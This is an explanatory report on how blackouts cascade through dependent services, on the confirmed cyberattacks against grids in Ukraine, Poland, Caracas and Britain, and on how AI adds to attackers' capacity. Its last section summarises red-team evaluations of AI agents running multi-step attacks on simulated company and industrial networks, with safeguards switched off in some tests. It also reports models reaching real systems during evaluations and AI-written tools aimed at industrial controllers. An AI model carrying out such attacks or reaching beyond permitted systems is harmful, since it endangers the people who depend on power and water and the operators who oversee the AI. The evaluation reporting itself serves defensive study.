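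For each sector, TAB's researchers examined what would stop, what would follow from that, and what reserves the sector had. TAB called the available literature and data very scattered and incomplete, so expert judgement had to fill many gaps. *A large-scale and prolonged power blackout* (2011), TAB's announcement of the findings, reports that nobody could guarantee the population's supply of essential goods after "just a few days".

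That estimate extrapolates well beyond the blackouts TAB could learn from, which were local and lasted a week at most. TAB expected the effects to multiply in a longer and wider blackout. Later blackouts don't contradict this, but they don't test it well either. The Iberian blackout ended within a day, and the Berlin outage of January 2026 lasted over four days but affected only one district while the rest of the city kept working.

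A written scenario can include things that are hard to put into a formula, such as how a prison feeds its inmates, but it is harder to update. If phone companies double their batteries, the experts have to think through the whole sequence again. Even so, people who need a single story to plan around usually start with a scenario, as the insurance market Lloyd's did when it estimated the losses from a cyberattack on the American grid.

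### Adding up the buffers

For each input a service needs, the buffer calculation adds the buffer to the time the input was lost. The service fails at the earliest of these times.

In the invented town below, the grid fails at hour 0. Everyone with a generator gets a diesel top-up just before the fuel supplier stops delivering.

| Service | Input it needs | Input lost at hour | Buffer | Fails at hour |
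|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone network | Grid power | 0 | 6 hours of battery | 6 |
| Fuel supplier | Phones, to take orders | 6 | 18 hours of orders already booked | 24 |
| Waterworks | Diesel deliveries | 24 | 24 hours of diesel, then 24 hours of water in the tower | 72 |
| Hospital | Diesel deliveries | 24 | 72 hours of diesel | 96 |
| Hospital | Mains water | 72 | 36 hours in its own tank | 108 |

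The hospital fails at hour 96, the earlier of its two possible failure times. It runs out of diesel because the phones had failed 90 hours earlier, which stopped the supplier from taking orders. Monitoring the hospital's fuel alone would not reveal this connection.

Doubling the hospital's fuel tank gains it only 12 hours, because the water still runs out at hour 108. A standing agreement with the fuel supplier works better. If the supplier visits the waterworks and the hospital every day without being called, and has enough fuel of its own to keep delivering until hour 120, the hospital lasts until hour 192, four days longer than with neither measure, without needing a bigger tank.

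Mathematically, a service's failure time is the total buffer time along the shortest chain of dependencies leading back to the grid, where "shortest" means the least time. Computers can find these chains quickly even for thousands of services. Loops of dependencies don't complicate the calculation, because a later failure can't make an earlier one happen sooner.

The rule needs adjusting when one input can replace another, because the service then fails only once it has lost both. Emergency calls, for example, fail only when the last network in range goes down.

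The rule also assumes that backup equipment works. *Terrorism and the Electric Power Delivery System* (National Research Council, 2012) reports that some hospital backup systems failed to operate in the August 2003 blackout, which makes their real buffer zero. If ten sites in a town each have a generator that starts 95% of the time, there is a 40% chance that at least one fails immediately. A careful planner runs the calculation many times with different generators failing, and also accounts for limited deliveries, since a supplier that is still open may have too few tankers to reach everyone.

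All this requires data on individual buildings. Argonne National Laboratory's *Onsite and Electric Power Backup Capabilities at Critical Infrastructure Facilities* (2016) analysed backup power using 3,174 surveys of American facilities from 2011 to 2014. Sandia, a US national laboratory, worked with the health service for American veterans on a model that helps hospitals decide whether to evacuate. It compares patients' needs with the resources the hospital expects to have left as the outage continues, so it can show care becoming inadequate while the hospital still has power.

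### Input-output models

In the 1930s the economist Wassily Leontief described an economy as a table showing how much each industry buys from every other. Yacov Haimes, Joost Santos and colleagues adapted the method to disasters by tracking lost function instead of money. Orsi and Santos (2009), in *Estimating Workforce-Related Economic Impact of a Pandemic on the Commonwealth of Virginia*, give the version that changes over time:

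`q(t+1) = q(t) + K[A*q(t) + c*(t) − q(t)]`

- `q(t)` is the share of its normal function that each service has lost at time t, from 0 (working normally) to 1 (stopped). Researchers call it inoperability.
- `A*` is a table of dependences. Its entry for water and power is the share of its function that the waterworks would lose if the power were completely off.
- `c*(t)` is any outside shock at time t, such as a flood at the waterworks.
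- `K` holds an adjustment rate for each service.

The expression in square brackets is the difference between the loss that a service's inputs imply and the loss it has already suffered. `K` sets the fraction of this gap that the service closes in each time step.

Suppose the power is completely off, water's dependence on it is 0.9, and the adjustment rate is 0.05 an hour. In the first hour the waterworks loses 5% of 90%, or 4.5% of its function. That leaves 85.5% still to lose, so it loses another 4.3% in the second hour. After t hours the loss is 0.9 × (1 − 0.95^t). The table compares this with a town whose water tower holds exactly 24 hours of supply and cannot be refilled.

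| Hours without power | Water lost, input-output model | Water lost, town with a 24-hour tank |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 24% | None |
| 12 | 41% | None |
| 24 | 64% | None until the tank empties |
| 72 | 88% | All |

Over three days the two columns give nearly the same total, the equivalent of 47 hours without any water for the smooth curve and 48 for the tank. An economist estimating the cost of a three-day blackout could use either. But if the power returns after 12 hours, the curve shows the town losing two-fifths of its water even though no taps have stopped. That is a serious error for timing, since most blackouts end within a day.

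Barker and Santos, in *Measuring the Efficacy of Inventory with a Dynamic Input-Output Model*, recognise that the standard equation can't show how a stock delays the start of a failure. They measure each service's ability to produce separately from its ability to deliver. A waterworks whose pumps have stopped can no longer produce water, but it delivers as usual until its tower is empty. Adding inventory makes the equation behave much more like the buffer rule, but the modeller then has to know how much each service stores.

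The equation handles partial failures that feed on each other better than the basic buffer rule does. *Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modeling of a System of Systems* (Clavijo Mesa, Di Maio and Zio, 2025) gives an example with two services. The first would lose 60% of its function if the second stopped, and the second would lose 30% if the first stopped. A shock that directly disables 80% of the second service ends up reducing its function by 98%, because the resulting losses in the first service reduce the second's function further.

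The adjustment rate, `K`, is harder to justify. Sellevåg (2021) explains in *Exploring Dynamic Inoperability Input-Output Modelling of Cascading Consequences*, a Norwegian defence research study, that `K` sets both how fast a service's output adjusts to the disruption during an outage and how fast the service recovers afterwards. Modellers usually estimate `K` from recovery times and call it a resilience coefficient. A higher value speeds up recovery, but it also makes the service fail sooner while the power is off. A battery, by contrast, delays the failure without slowing recovery.

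The numbers in the dependence table are another weak point. Many studies calculate them from national accounts, which record what industries buy from each other. In the formula Sellevåg gives, water's dependence on power is the share of the water company's output that power companies buy. If they buy 2% of the water, the entry is 0.02, even if the pumps can't run at all without electricity. The calculation traces losses back from power stations to their suppliers, but a blackout spreads forward to their customers. It therefore doesn't show when taps will run dry, though it can still be useful for estimating costs. *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input–Output Methods*, a study of power outages caused by natural hazards, uses it explicitly for "upstream" economic losses.

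The alternative is to ask people who run the services how badly they would cope. On Sellevåg's scale, experts score each dependence from 0 for no effect to 0.5 for a complete stop. The answers depend on how long the outage lasts, so Sellevåg recommends separate tables for seven durations, from under two hours to more than a week. Clavijo Mesa and colleagues instead vary the dependence with how much of the supplying service has failed. A small power failure barely affects a phone network with backup batteries, but a total blackout can bring it down. Both approaches replace one fixed number with several, which brings the smooth curve closer to the sudden drop in service when a tank runs empty.

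### Network models

A network model represents infrastructure as points joined by links, such as substations joined by power lines. It can show which parts fail together, which the input-output equation can't do because it treats each sector as a single unit.

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models two networks in which each point depends on a partner in the other, as a power station and its control computer depend on each other. A point works only if its partner works and both belong to the main connected part of their own networks. The model deletes some points at random, which disables their partners in the other network. Those losses cut off more points there, whose partners in the first network then fail too, and so on until no more points fail.

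Coupled networks collapse suddenly. A single random network with an average of four links per point has a connected core that shrinks gradually and disappears once about 75% of its points are gone. Two such networks coupled together collapse when about 39% are gone. Just before that threshold, about 31% of the points still work together, and just past it almost none do. In general, coupled networks need an average of about 2.45 links per surviving point to keep a connected core, while a single network needs only 1.

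This became an influential picture of how modern societies could fail, since it suggests that connecting the grid more closely to communications makes both more fragile. But a failed power line can overload another hundreds of miles away, so failures don't simply spread between neighbouring points. *Do topological models provide good information about electricity infrastructure vulnerability?* (Hines, Cotilla-Sanchez and Blumsack, 2010) compared measures based only on the layout of links with a model that included the flow of power. It found a correlation of only about 0.48 between lost connections and the size of the simulated blackout, where 1 would be a perfect match, and concluded that layout alone can mislead.

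Korkali, Veneman and colleagues (2014), in *Reducing Cascading Failure Risk by Increasing Infrastructure Network Interdependency*, tested the coupling result directly. They took a model of the Polish grid with 2,383 points, linked it to a communication network and made 5% of the points fail at random. In a layout-only model like Buldyrev's, more coupling always made things worse. They then added power flows and let operators use the communication links to see overloads and reduce demand or generation before more lines tripped. They tried three versions:

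- Communications have batteries and keep working when the power fails. More coupling made the grid more robust.
- Communications may fail where customers lose power, with a probability that matches the share of local demand cut off. More coupling still made the grid more robust.
- Customers and generators at a point drop out as soon as its communications fail. More coupling made the grid weaker.

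Buldyrev's conclusion therefore depends on the assumption that equipment shuts off as soon as it loses its control link, which engineers try hard to prevent. Where equipment keeps running without the link, the link does much more good than harm.

*Data-Calibrated Climate Outage Stress Testing for Joint Power-Communication Networks* (Graham, Webster and colleagues, May 2026) uses more than 525,000 American outage records from 2015 to 2023 to set the size of the initial damage in four scenarios. The scenarios run on a standard test grid with communication equipment added. The combined system has 446 components, each of which can be working, degraded or failed.

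| Scenario | Failed at the start | Affected at the end | Added by the cascade | Function remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inland natural disaster | 68 | 93 | 25 | 82% |
| Moderate coastal storm | 90 | 111 | 21 | 77% |
| Coastal winter storm | 111 | 129 | 18 | 72% |
| Extreme coastal storm | 158 | 179 | 21 | 60% |

The cascades stopped within three steps and added only 18 to 25 affected components, some of which were degraded rather than failed. The initial damage caused most of the harm, and there was no sign of Buldyrev's runaway collapse.

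This is useful evidence that coupled networks don't have to collapse, but the outage records calibrate only the initial damage in each scenario, through a scaling rule that Graham and colleagues say is not a physical conversion. The records were not used to test how failures then spread. Graham and colleagues also say that the three-step limit is a feature of their test system and shouldn't be taken as universal. Using the same cascade model with different scenarios, Ganbold and colleagues found that communication equipment failed at 2.5 times the rate of power nodes.

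A step in these models is one round of updating and has no fixed length. It might stand for a relay tripping in a tenth of a second or a battery running down over six hours. Steps in newer machine-learning models have no fixed length either. In *Predicting Cascade Failures in Interdependent Urban Infrastructure Networks*, Tang, Piao and colleagues (2025) trained one such model on linked electricity, road, communication and building networks. It predicts which points will eventually fail, but not when, and is more accurate than the models they compared it with.

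### Checking the models against real blackouts

The Iberian phone networks are the best test because Ookla's signal data cover the whole day. INESC TEC estimates that mast batteries last two to eight hours. If battery life were spread evenly over that range and the power stayed off everywhere, a third of the masts would be out of service by hour 4 and all of them by hour 8. Coverage loss in Spain actually peaked at about hour 9, when over half of users in many regions had no signal.

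The buffer calculation got the timing about right but greatly overstated the loss because it left out restoration. Spain's operators had restored about half of demand by hour 10.5. If half of the masts also had power again by then, the estimate falls from all users cut off to about half, close to what Ookla recorded. The match is partly luck, since some masts had generators and a phone can often reach another mast. The calculation also predicts no failures before hour 2, but by then about 12% of users on the worst-affected Spanish operator had no signal, probably because some masts had little or no battery.

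The input-output equation fits mobile signal loss better than the water tank example suggests. In Portugal, just over 10% of users had lost signal at hour 2. With a dependence of 0.9, that implies an adjustment rate of 0.057 an hour, and the equation then gives a loss of 34% at hour 8 and 39% at hour 9.5. The recorded loss was more than one user in three. A smooth curve works for thousands of masts because their batteries run out at different times, even though each mast fails all at once.

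But this fit used data from the blackout itself to set the rate, so it shows only that the curve can describe a blackout after the fact. A single national figure also leaves out the wide gap between operators.

Models match the record much worse when their rates and dependences are chosen in advance. In Sellevåg's illustrative case, which adapts Italian expert estimates, the dependence of communications on electricity is 0.05 for an outage of 6 to 12 hours. Taken at face value, this means phone networks would lose about 5% of their function in a total blackout. Doubling that to 10% is fairer, because the expert scale gives a complete stop only 0.5, but the loss in the Iberian record is still several times higher.

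The timing in that case also depends on the model's assumptions. Sellevåg simulates a 12-hour outage, and the sectors it affects indirectly reach their worst point 40 to 80 hours after it begins, far later than the Iberian phone networks did. The peak is late because Sellevåg assumes that every sector takes seven days to recover. That corresponds to a rate of about 0.027 an hour, at which a dependent service reaches its worst point about 43 hours after the outage starts. The same slow rate applies to the electricity sector, which by hour 12 has lost only about 14% of its function, whereas a real grid can collapse completely in under a minute.

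The Texas water crisis shows why models need separate rates for onset and recovery. Boil notices took about three days to reach their peak, and five days later 53% of the people affected at the peak were still under one. The water example's recovery rate of 0.05 an hour would have left only 0.2% under notice by then. Matching the record requires about a tenth of that rate. The buffer rule also falls short on recovery, because it gives the time a service fails but not how long it takes to restart.

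The buffer rule was also too optimistic in Texas. Many towns keep about a day of water in their towers, but some water systems lost pressure on the first day of the power cuts because the cold had raised demand and damaged equipment.

Input-output models are rarely checked against real events. Cimellaro, Crupi and colleagues applied one to New York's infrastructure in *Modeling Interdependencies of Critical Infrastructures after Hurricane Sandy*. Orsi and Santos used theirs to estimate the cost of a four-week pandemic in Virginia, but said the results were hard to verify because there was too little historical data. They compared their estimate, 1.2% to 2.8% of the state's economic output, with the US Congressional Budget Office's national estimate of about 2.25%. The two were close, but agreement between estimates is much weaker support for a model than agreement with a real event.

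Network models represent the grid collapse itself poorly. The Iberian cascade was as abrupt as the one in Buldyrev's model, but rising voltage caused it, not the grid breaking into disconnected pieces. The models by Korkali and colleagues and by Hines and colleagues include power flows, but they treat voltage as constant and ignore reactive power, so they could not have produced the Iberian blackout either.

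Power and phones also affected each other on a different timescale in Iberia than in Buldyrev's model, where a failed communication point takes its power station down with it. Most Iberian masts kept working for hours after the grid failed, and their later failure slowed the restart. An accurate model would therefore place this feedback in the recovery, where losing phones makes each switching step take longer.

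### What the models leave out

The models don't account for improvisation, such as when Portuguese hospitals postponed operations to save diesel. Improvisation usually makes the real outcome better than the calculated one. In the invented town, hospital staff with four days' warning would send someone to the fuel depot by car, so a planner who treats the hour-96 failure as certain is probably too pessimistic.

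People also make blackouts worse, for example by all using mobile networks at once or filling containers while water tanks are draining. Most models leave out these logical dependencies. A modeller can guess how much use will rise, but the actual increase depends on what people hear and whether they believe it.

The two kinds of error have opposite effects, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel. Extra demand tends to come in the first hours, when people fill up their cars and baths. Improvisation takes longer, because people have to notice the problem, find equipment and get there. A buffer calculation therefore tends to be too optimistic about the first day and too pessimistic about the fourth. A range for each buffer reflects this uncertainty better than a single number. In the invented town, if every buffer could be a quarter shorter or longer, the hospital's diesel would run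 out between hour 72 and hour 120.

The biggest obstacle is missing data. Nazari and colleagues report that limited access to detailed records holds back models built from individual components. Phone companies don't publish the battery life of each mast, and during the Texas freeze even the people running the grid lacked information that a model would need. Companies have good reason to keep such details secret, because a list of which sites fail first would also help an attacker.

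Some of the most useful data would be much less sensitive. A table showing what share of masts, pumping stations or care homes had failed after 4, 12 and 24 hours would let researchers test a model without naming any site. Ookla's signal readings provide this kind of data for phones because millions of handsets report their own coverage. No one collects anything similar for water pressure, fuel sales or generators across a whole region, so models of those services rely mostly on design figures and expert estimates.

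## What have cyberattacks done to power grids so far?

Hackers have caused three publicly confirmed blackouts, all in Ukraine. The biggest left about 225,000 customers without power for up to six hours. In December 2025 attackers damaged control equipment at Polish wind and solar sites, but nobody lost power.

Two cases from 2026 are harder to classify. Parts of Caracas went dark during an American military raid, but people disagree about the cause. In Britain a cyberattack hit a small generator, and the government has neither named the attacker nor confirmed the four-day shutdown that newspapers reported.

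| Date | Place | Who lost power | For how long | How service came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2015 | Western Ukraine | About 225,000 customers | Up to about 6 hours | Crews switched equipment by hand |
| December 2016 | Kyiv | Part of the city | About 1 hour | Operators switched equipment by hand |
| October 2022 | Ukraine, place undisclosed | Undisclosed | Unknown | Undisclosed |
| December 2025 | Poland | Nobody | None | Operators restarted one heat plant's turbine |
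| 3 January 2026 | Caracas (cause disputed) | Parts of the city | Minutes in some districts, into the next day in others | Repair crews restored it district by district |
| July 2026 | Britain (attacker unconfirmed) | Nobody | None | Undisclosed |

### Three blackouts in Ukraine

The 2015 attack was the first publicly acknowledged cyberattack to cut power to a utility's customers. American grid-security specialists published an investigation in March 2016. According to the law firm Hunton's summary of it, the attackers studied the utility's systems undetected for about six months, then struck several places within 30 minutes. The investigators considered this long study the attackers' greatest strength, ahead of their tools or expertise.

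Power was back within hours, but the operators worked under constraints for a long time afterwards. A utility that has to send people to its substations can still supply power, but it responds more slowly to the next fault.

The attack caused about 140,000 person-days of outage, assuming 2.5 people per customer and a full six hours without power for all of them. That is small compared with the Berlin cable fire of January 2026, which caused up to 435,000, and the Iberian blackout, which caused roughly 19 million. The outage also ended before most water towers and generator tanks would have run dry.

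A year later the same hackers cut power to part of Kyiv for about an hour, according to The Record's *Ukraine energy facility took unique Sandworm hit on day of missile strikes* (2023). Security researchers call the group Sandworm and link it to Russian military intelligence.

Sandworm succeeded a third time during the full-scale war. The group began breaking into a Ukrainian energy facility in June 2022 and cut its power in mid-October, shortly before Russia fired missiles at infrastructure across the country. Mandiant, the security company that investigated, has not published the location or the number of people affected. It couldn't work out how long the outage lasted because the missiles hit the same city and led to emergency shutdowns of several hours.

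The Record also reports two failed attempts. Soon after the invasion began, Sandworm attacked a Ukrainian energy provider with an improved version of its 2016 software. In September 2023, Ukrainian officials said they had stopped Fancy Bear, another Russian military group, from attacking a critical energy facility.

### Poland, where nobody lost power

On 29 December 2025, in cold and snowy weather, attackers hit more than 30 Polish wind and solar farms, a manufacturing company, and a heat and power plant that supplies heat to almost half a million customers. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency team, compares the attacks to arson because their only purpose was destruction.

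At the wind and solar farms, the attackers damaged the equipment that lets the local grid company monitor and control each site remotely, but the farms kept generating power. The American agency CISA repeated the Polish warning in a February 2026 alert, reprinted as Manufacturing Business Technology's *Poland Energy Sector Cyber Incident Highlights OT and ICS Security Gaps*. The alert describes the result as a "loss of view and control". This matters even without an outage, because staff who can't monitor a site or send it instructions have fewer ways to respond if something else goes wrong.

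The attackers had been inside the large heat plant's network for a long time and had stolen sensitive operational information. When they tried to wipe the plant's computers, its security software blocked the attempt.

The attack did briefly stop a smaller heat plant, which serves 50,000 residents. It shut down a steam turbine and the system that treats the plant's process water, interrupting the joint production of heat and electricity. Staff reacted quickly, and homes kept their heating. The public learned of this only in August 2026, from CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026).

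Investigators disagree about which Russian group was responsible. CERT Polska blames Static Tundra, which analysts link to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. The Hacker News (2026) reports that two security companies, ESET and Dragos, had blamed a different group with moderate confidence. If CERT Polska is right, Static Tundra has started to carry out destructive attacks, of which it had no earlier public record.

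### Caracas: bullets, computers or both?

On 3 January 2026 American forces captured the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, in a night raid on Caracas, and parts of the city lost power. President Trump told reporters that the lights were off "due to a certain expertise that we have". General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said Cyber Command had helped to layer effects for the operation. Many news outlets concluded that hackers had cut the power.

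There is some evidence that a cyberattack contributed to the blackout during the Maduro raid. Power returned to several affected substations within two hours, and one expert quoted in Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026) said bombed equipment would not have come back so fast.

The evidence of physical damage is much stronger. Videos and photographs show bullet holes, wrecked equipment and oil leaks at at least three substations. Grid specialists who reviewed the images for CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* (2026) thought the damage alone could explain the outages. A state power company statement archived by the monitoring group Airwars (2026) lists some districts with power restored by 4 January and many more still without it, which fits wrecked equipment better than switched-off computers.

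The quick recoveries don't settle what caused the outages, because a utility can often supply a district by another route before it repairs the damaged equipment, as Berlin's utility did. CyberScoop also interviewed Valentina Aguana, a Venezuelan systems engineer, whose team saw no citywide blackout but found that a few areas lost power for minutes and others for a couple of hours. A short cyberattack in some places and gunfire in others would produce roughly that pattern.

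No official has confirmed that a cyberattack caused the outage. Neither the Pentagon nor Cyber Command had publicly said so by February. In *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd* (2026), the head of Cyber Command praised the command's part in the raid and mentioned "cyber effects and intelligence", but not the grid. In September the CIA's deputy director, Michael Ellis, credited cyber operations with the intelligence that located Maduro, according to Matishak (2026), in *CIA official touts agency's Cyber Mission Center in capture of Venezuela's Maduro*. He didn't mention the grid either.

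It seems fairest to class Caracas as a military strike in which a cyberattack may have caused some of the shorter outages. Even if officials confirm the cyberattack's role, it would be weak evidence of what hackers can do alone, because the grid was old and underfunded and the raid involved about 150 aircraft.

### A British generator goes offline

On 22 August 2026 the Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran had shut down a small British power plant for four days in July. The government has confirmed that an incident affected a small generator and never put the wider energy system at risk (Stan, 2026, *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days*). Ministers have not attributed it to Iran or anyone else.

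The energy minister, Michael Shanks, wrote that "nobody lost power" and called the generator "tiny". He would not say when or where the attack happened, according to The Jerusalem Post's *UK briefs energy chiefs after Iran cyber attack targets small power generator* (2026). His department later briefed the heads of energy companies on how to protect themselves.

Two reports seem to conflict on what the National Cyber Security Centre was told. *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (Zorz, 2026) repeats the Telegraph's account that the centre received a report of the incident. *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (Irish Times, 2026) says the centre is understood to have had no reports of outages from regulated power station operators. Both could be true if the plant is too small for those regulations to apply.

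The four days measure how long a generator was out of use, and no household went without power as a result. The Financial Times described the site as a peaker plant, a type that often runs for only a few hours a week, so the country may have lost very little electricity. The case is more worrying as evidence about recovery. If the newspapers are right, a small operator needed four days to get one generator working again, much longer than Ukrainian crews took to reconnect 225,000 customers.

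### Why the outages have been short

The 2015 attack did not damage the lines or transformers, so crews could restore power by hand. Retired Rear Admiral Mark Montgomery told CyberScoop, "A cyberattack is reversible, so it's temporary." That is true only where a utility still has the staff to work without its computers.

Attackers also seem to need a lot of time. They spent about six months inside Ukrainian systems before the 2015 blackout and about four before the one in 2022. Montgomery guessed that finding targets for hackers in the Caracas operation took months, while finding targets for weapons took only days. These periods are probably longer than the minimum, since an attacker who is ready may wait for the right day. Sandworm's 2022 outage came just before a wave of missiles, perhaps not by coincidence. Mandiant thought the group was by then using lighter, more generic tools, which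 take less time and money to prepare.

### What does a small record prove?

Eleven years have passed since the 2015 attack, and no cyberattack is known to have blacked out millions of people. If such attacks happened at random, once every four years on average, there would be about a 6% chance of going eleven years without one. If they happened once a decade on average, the chance would be about 33%. The record is therefore good evidence against a large attack every year or two, but poor evidence against one every ten years.

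The calculation is also too simple, because governments decide when to attack. Several may be able to black out part of a rival's grid but prefer not to, since the rival might treat it as an act of war or do the same in return. General Rudd told Congress that Cyber Command carried out more than 8,000 missions in 2025, according to New Kerala's *US Cyber and Special Ops Now Central to Modern Warfare* (2026). None is publicly known to have cut a country's power. Past attacks cluster around wars. Two of Ukraine's three blackouts came before the full-scale invasion, but the country was already fighting Russian-backed forces in the east. The British report appeared after the United Kingdom let American forces use its bases against Iran. If restraint explains why there have been so few attacks, it could end quickly in a crisis.

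Ukraine is the strongest evidence that attackers' restraint alone does not explain why cyberattacks have caused so few blackouts. Russia has had strong reasons to cut Ukraine's power since it invaded in February 2022, and no apparent scruples about it. It has mostly used missiles and drones, which at times in 2022 left millions of people without power every day. By late 2023, investigators had publicly confirmed one blackout from a cyberattack since the invasion. Either explosives work better or Ukraine's defenders had become very good at stopping cyberattacks. John Hultquist, Mandiant's chief analyst, favoured the second explanation. If he is right, a country that has never faced such attacks might do considerably worse than Ukraine.

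The other reason for doubt is that attackers may already have unused access. In *US grid grows more vulnerable to cyberattacks* (McDonnell, 2026), Alexander Fitzsimmons, a senior American energy official, says the country has avoided a large-scale breach of its grid. But he thinks hackers have probably got into infrastructure companies' office networks and are waiting. Some of the small municipal utilities that supply military bases have one person looking after their computers. Rudd describes Chinese efforts to "burrow into" American infrastructure and prepare for an attack in a crisis.

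A state with hidden access to a grid would want to save it for a day that mattered, because using it alerts defenders, who will then hunt for it and close it. Outside observers therefore can't tell from a quiet decade whether intruders have extensive access or none.

This argument is limited because officials have published little of the evidence, and Rudd was speaking to the committee that oversees his command. Attackers inside an office network also have much left to do before they can control *operational technology*, the computers and controllers that run physical equipment. The Polish attackers had deep access to the large heat plant and chose the day of their attack, but still failed to stop the plant. Access is better understood as saving attackers some months of work than as letting them cause a blackout whenever they want.

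Some attacks may also never become public. Mandiant described the 2022 outage only about a year afterwards, and the British government discussed its generator only after a newspaper had the story. Investigators did not at first know why the smaller Polish plant had stopped. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, they suspected an attack because they already knew of the others. If the plant had stopped on an ordinary day, its operator might have logged it as a fault. The analysis recommends that companies report unexplained failures as well as confirmed incidents.

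Any grid cyberattacks missing from the public record were probably small or failed. Nobody can hide a blackout that affects millions of people, and governments investigate those closely, as Spain did in 2025.

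## What does AI add to an attacker's capacity?

So far AI has mainly made it faster and cheaper for attackers to break into ordinary computer networks. There is less evidence that it helps them damage industrial equipment, though models are improving quickly on tests of that ability. Government agencies have found AI-written tools aimed at industrial controllers, but nobody has publicly linked a blackout to AI.

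Security researchers use the word *uplift* for the extra success, speed or reach an attacker gets from AI. More people could attack if AI replaces skills that used to take years to learn. Each attacker could try more often or work on many targets at once. Intrusions could take less time, which would give defenders less chance to notice them. An attacker might also need fewer industrial specialists who know what a turbine or a pumping station will do when someone changes its settings.

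More attempts help an attacker only if each one has some chance of working. A hundred independent attempts at 1% each give a 63% chance of at least one success. But if every attempt fails for the same reason, such as the attacker not understanding the plant, the hundredth is no more likely to work than the first. Easy repetition is therefore a bigger threat to small operators with ordinary security gaps than to plants that only a specialist could disrupt.

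### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack without human help. One range, Cooling Tower, imitates an industrial control system, and the others imitate company networks.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. With the same amount of computing, the average number of steps completed in a 32-step attack on a company network rose from 1.7 to 9.8. Using ten times as much computing improved results by up to 59% and required no particular skill from the person running the model. In a seven-step attack on an industrial test range, the newest models completed an average of only 1.2 to 1.4 steps.

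Results improved quickly after that.

| AISI result | Simulated network | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| To February 2026 | Industrial (Cooling Tower) | Best models average 1.2 to 1.4 of 7 steps |
| April 2026 | Industrial (Cooling Tower) | Claude Mythos Preview doesn't finish |
| May 2026 | Industrial (Cooling Tower) | A newer version of the same model finishes in 3 of 10 attempts |
| December 2026 | Company (Zero Energy) | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeed in every completed run |

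In April, AISI noted that the model had got stuck on the office-computing parts of Cooling Tower, so its failure revealed little about its industrial skills. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports the May result of three successes in ten attempts. That is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, but it shows that a model could complete the whole sequence. Several stronger models have come out since, so the result probably understates what the best ones can do now.

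These ranges are easier than real targets. In May, AISI described them as small, undefended networks in which the attacker already has a way in, and said it didn't know how the skills would carry over to defended systems. There is some evidence that the skills carry over to poorly protected systems. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, in most cases by basic means.

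Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's ranges, simulates a company network rather than a power station. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the range has stronger security than the earlier company range and no deliberately planted way in. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never solved it. The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so members of the public would not get the same results with the same models.

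Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, the fastest of which took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. At that price, a thousand attempts would cost $50,000, which a modest criminal group could afford.

These results matter most for the early part of an attack on a grid. Attackers spent months inside Ukrainian networks before cutting the power, and AI can probably shorten the time they spend moving through office computers. Attackers would still have to reach the operational technology and know what to do there.

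### Attack plans on paper

Frenos, an American industrial security vendor, tested how well models can plan that later part. Sabin (2026), in *AI is getting better at hacking power, water systems*, reports that its researchers ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to build a complete attack plan. The researchers gave each model an objective and information about a possible target, and the model had to work out the steps in between.

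Three of the ten models produced a successful plan in roughly 90% of attempts, and the rest did much worse. Three others that Frenos also counted as frontier models succeeded in 17.9% to 31.9% of attempts. Among models whose weights anyone can download, the best foreign one succeeded in 36.2% and the best American one in 5.2%.

The gaps between the models' scores are too wide to be chance. If Frenos divided the attempts equally, each model had about 250, and luck would move a score of 32% by only about six points either way. The weaker models may have refused the task, because developers train them to turn down requests like this, or they may have been worse at planning. Frenos did not name the models, so outsiders can't check which explanation is right or whether the three best are on sale to the public.

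Scoring a plan on paper also doesn't test whether it would work in practice. If a real attack needed seven steps and each had a 90% chance of working, the whole plan would work only 48% of the time. Real plants also differ from their documentation, and their staff may notice something odd. On the other hand, Harry Thomas, co-founder of Frenos, makes a fair point that the researchers used a fairly simple setup and that better supporting software could have raised the scores, though his company has a commercial reason to stress the danger.

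The study is good evidence that some models can organise industrial knowledge into a plausible sequence. It doesn't measure how often such a sequence would stop a real plant.

### What officials have seen in real attacks

Programmable logic controllers are the small industrial computers that open valves and start pumps. *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA, August 2026) reports that attackers were using AI to write tools aimed at American installations of this widely used family of controllers, and disguising the tools as ordinary monitoring software. Energy and water were among the sectors most often targeted.

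The agencies judged that the attackers were exploring targets, improving their tools and preparing to cause disruption later. They warned that disrupted services, equipment damage and safety incidents could follow, but reported none from these tools. The Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI, at George Mason University, describes the activity as mainly reconnaissance and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks. The agencies also wrote that AI was "dramatically reducing" the expertise and time such tools require. They gave no measurement, so this is best read as the judgement of people who have examined the tools.

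At about the same time, hackers altered the water pressure in some American towns, and officials issued precautionary boil-water notices. *AI is supercharging hacks of everyday utilities* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the same kind of controller played a key role in those attacks. No one has shown publicly that the attackers needed AI. Markus Mueller of Nozomi Networks, an industrial security company, had medium confidence that the same group was behind the reported attack on a small British generator.

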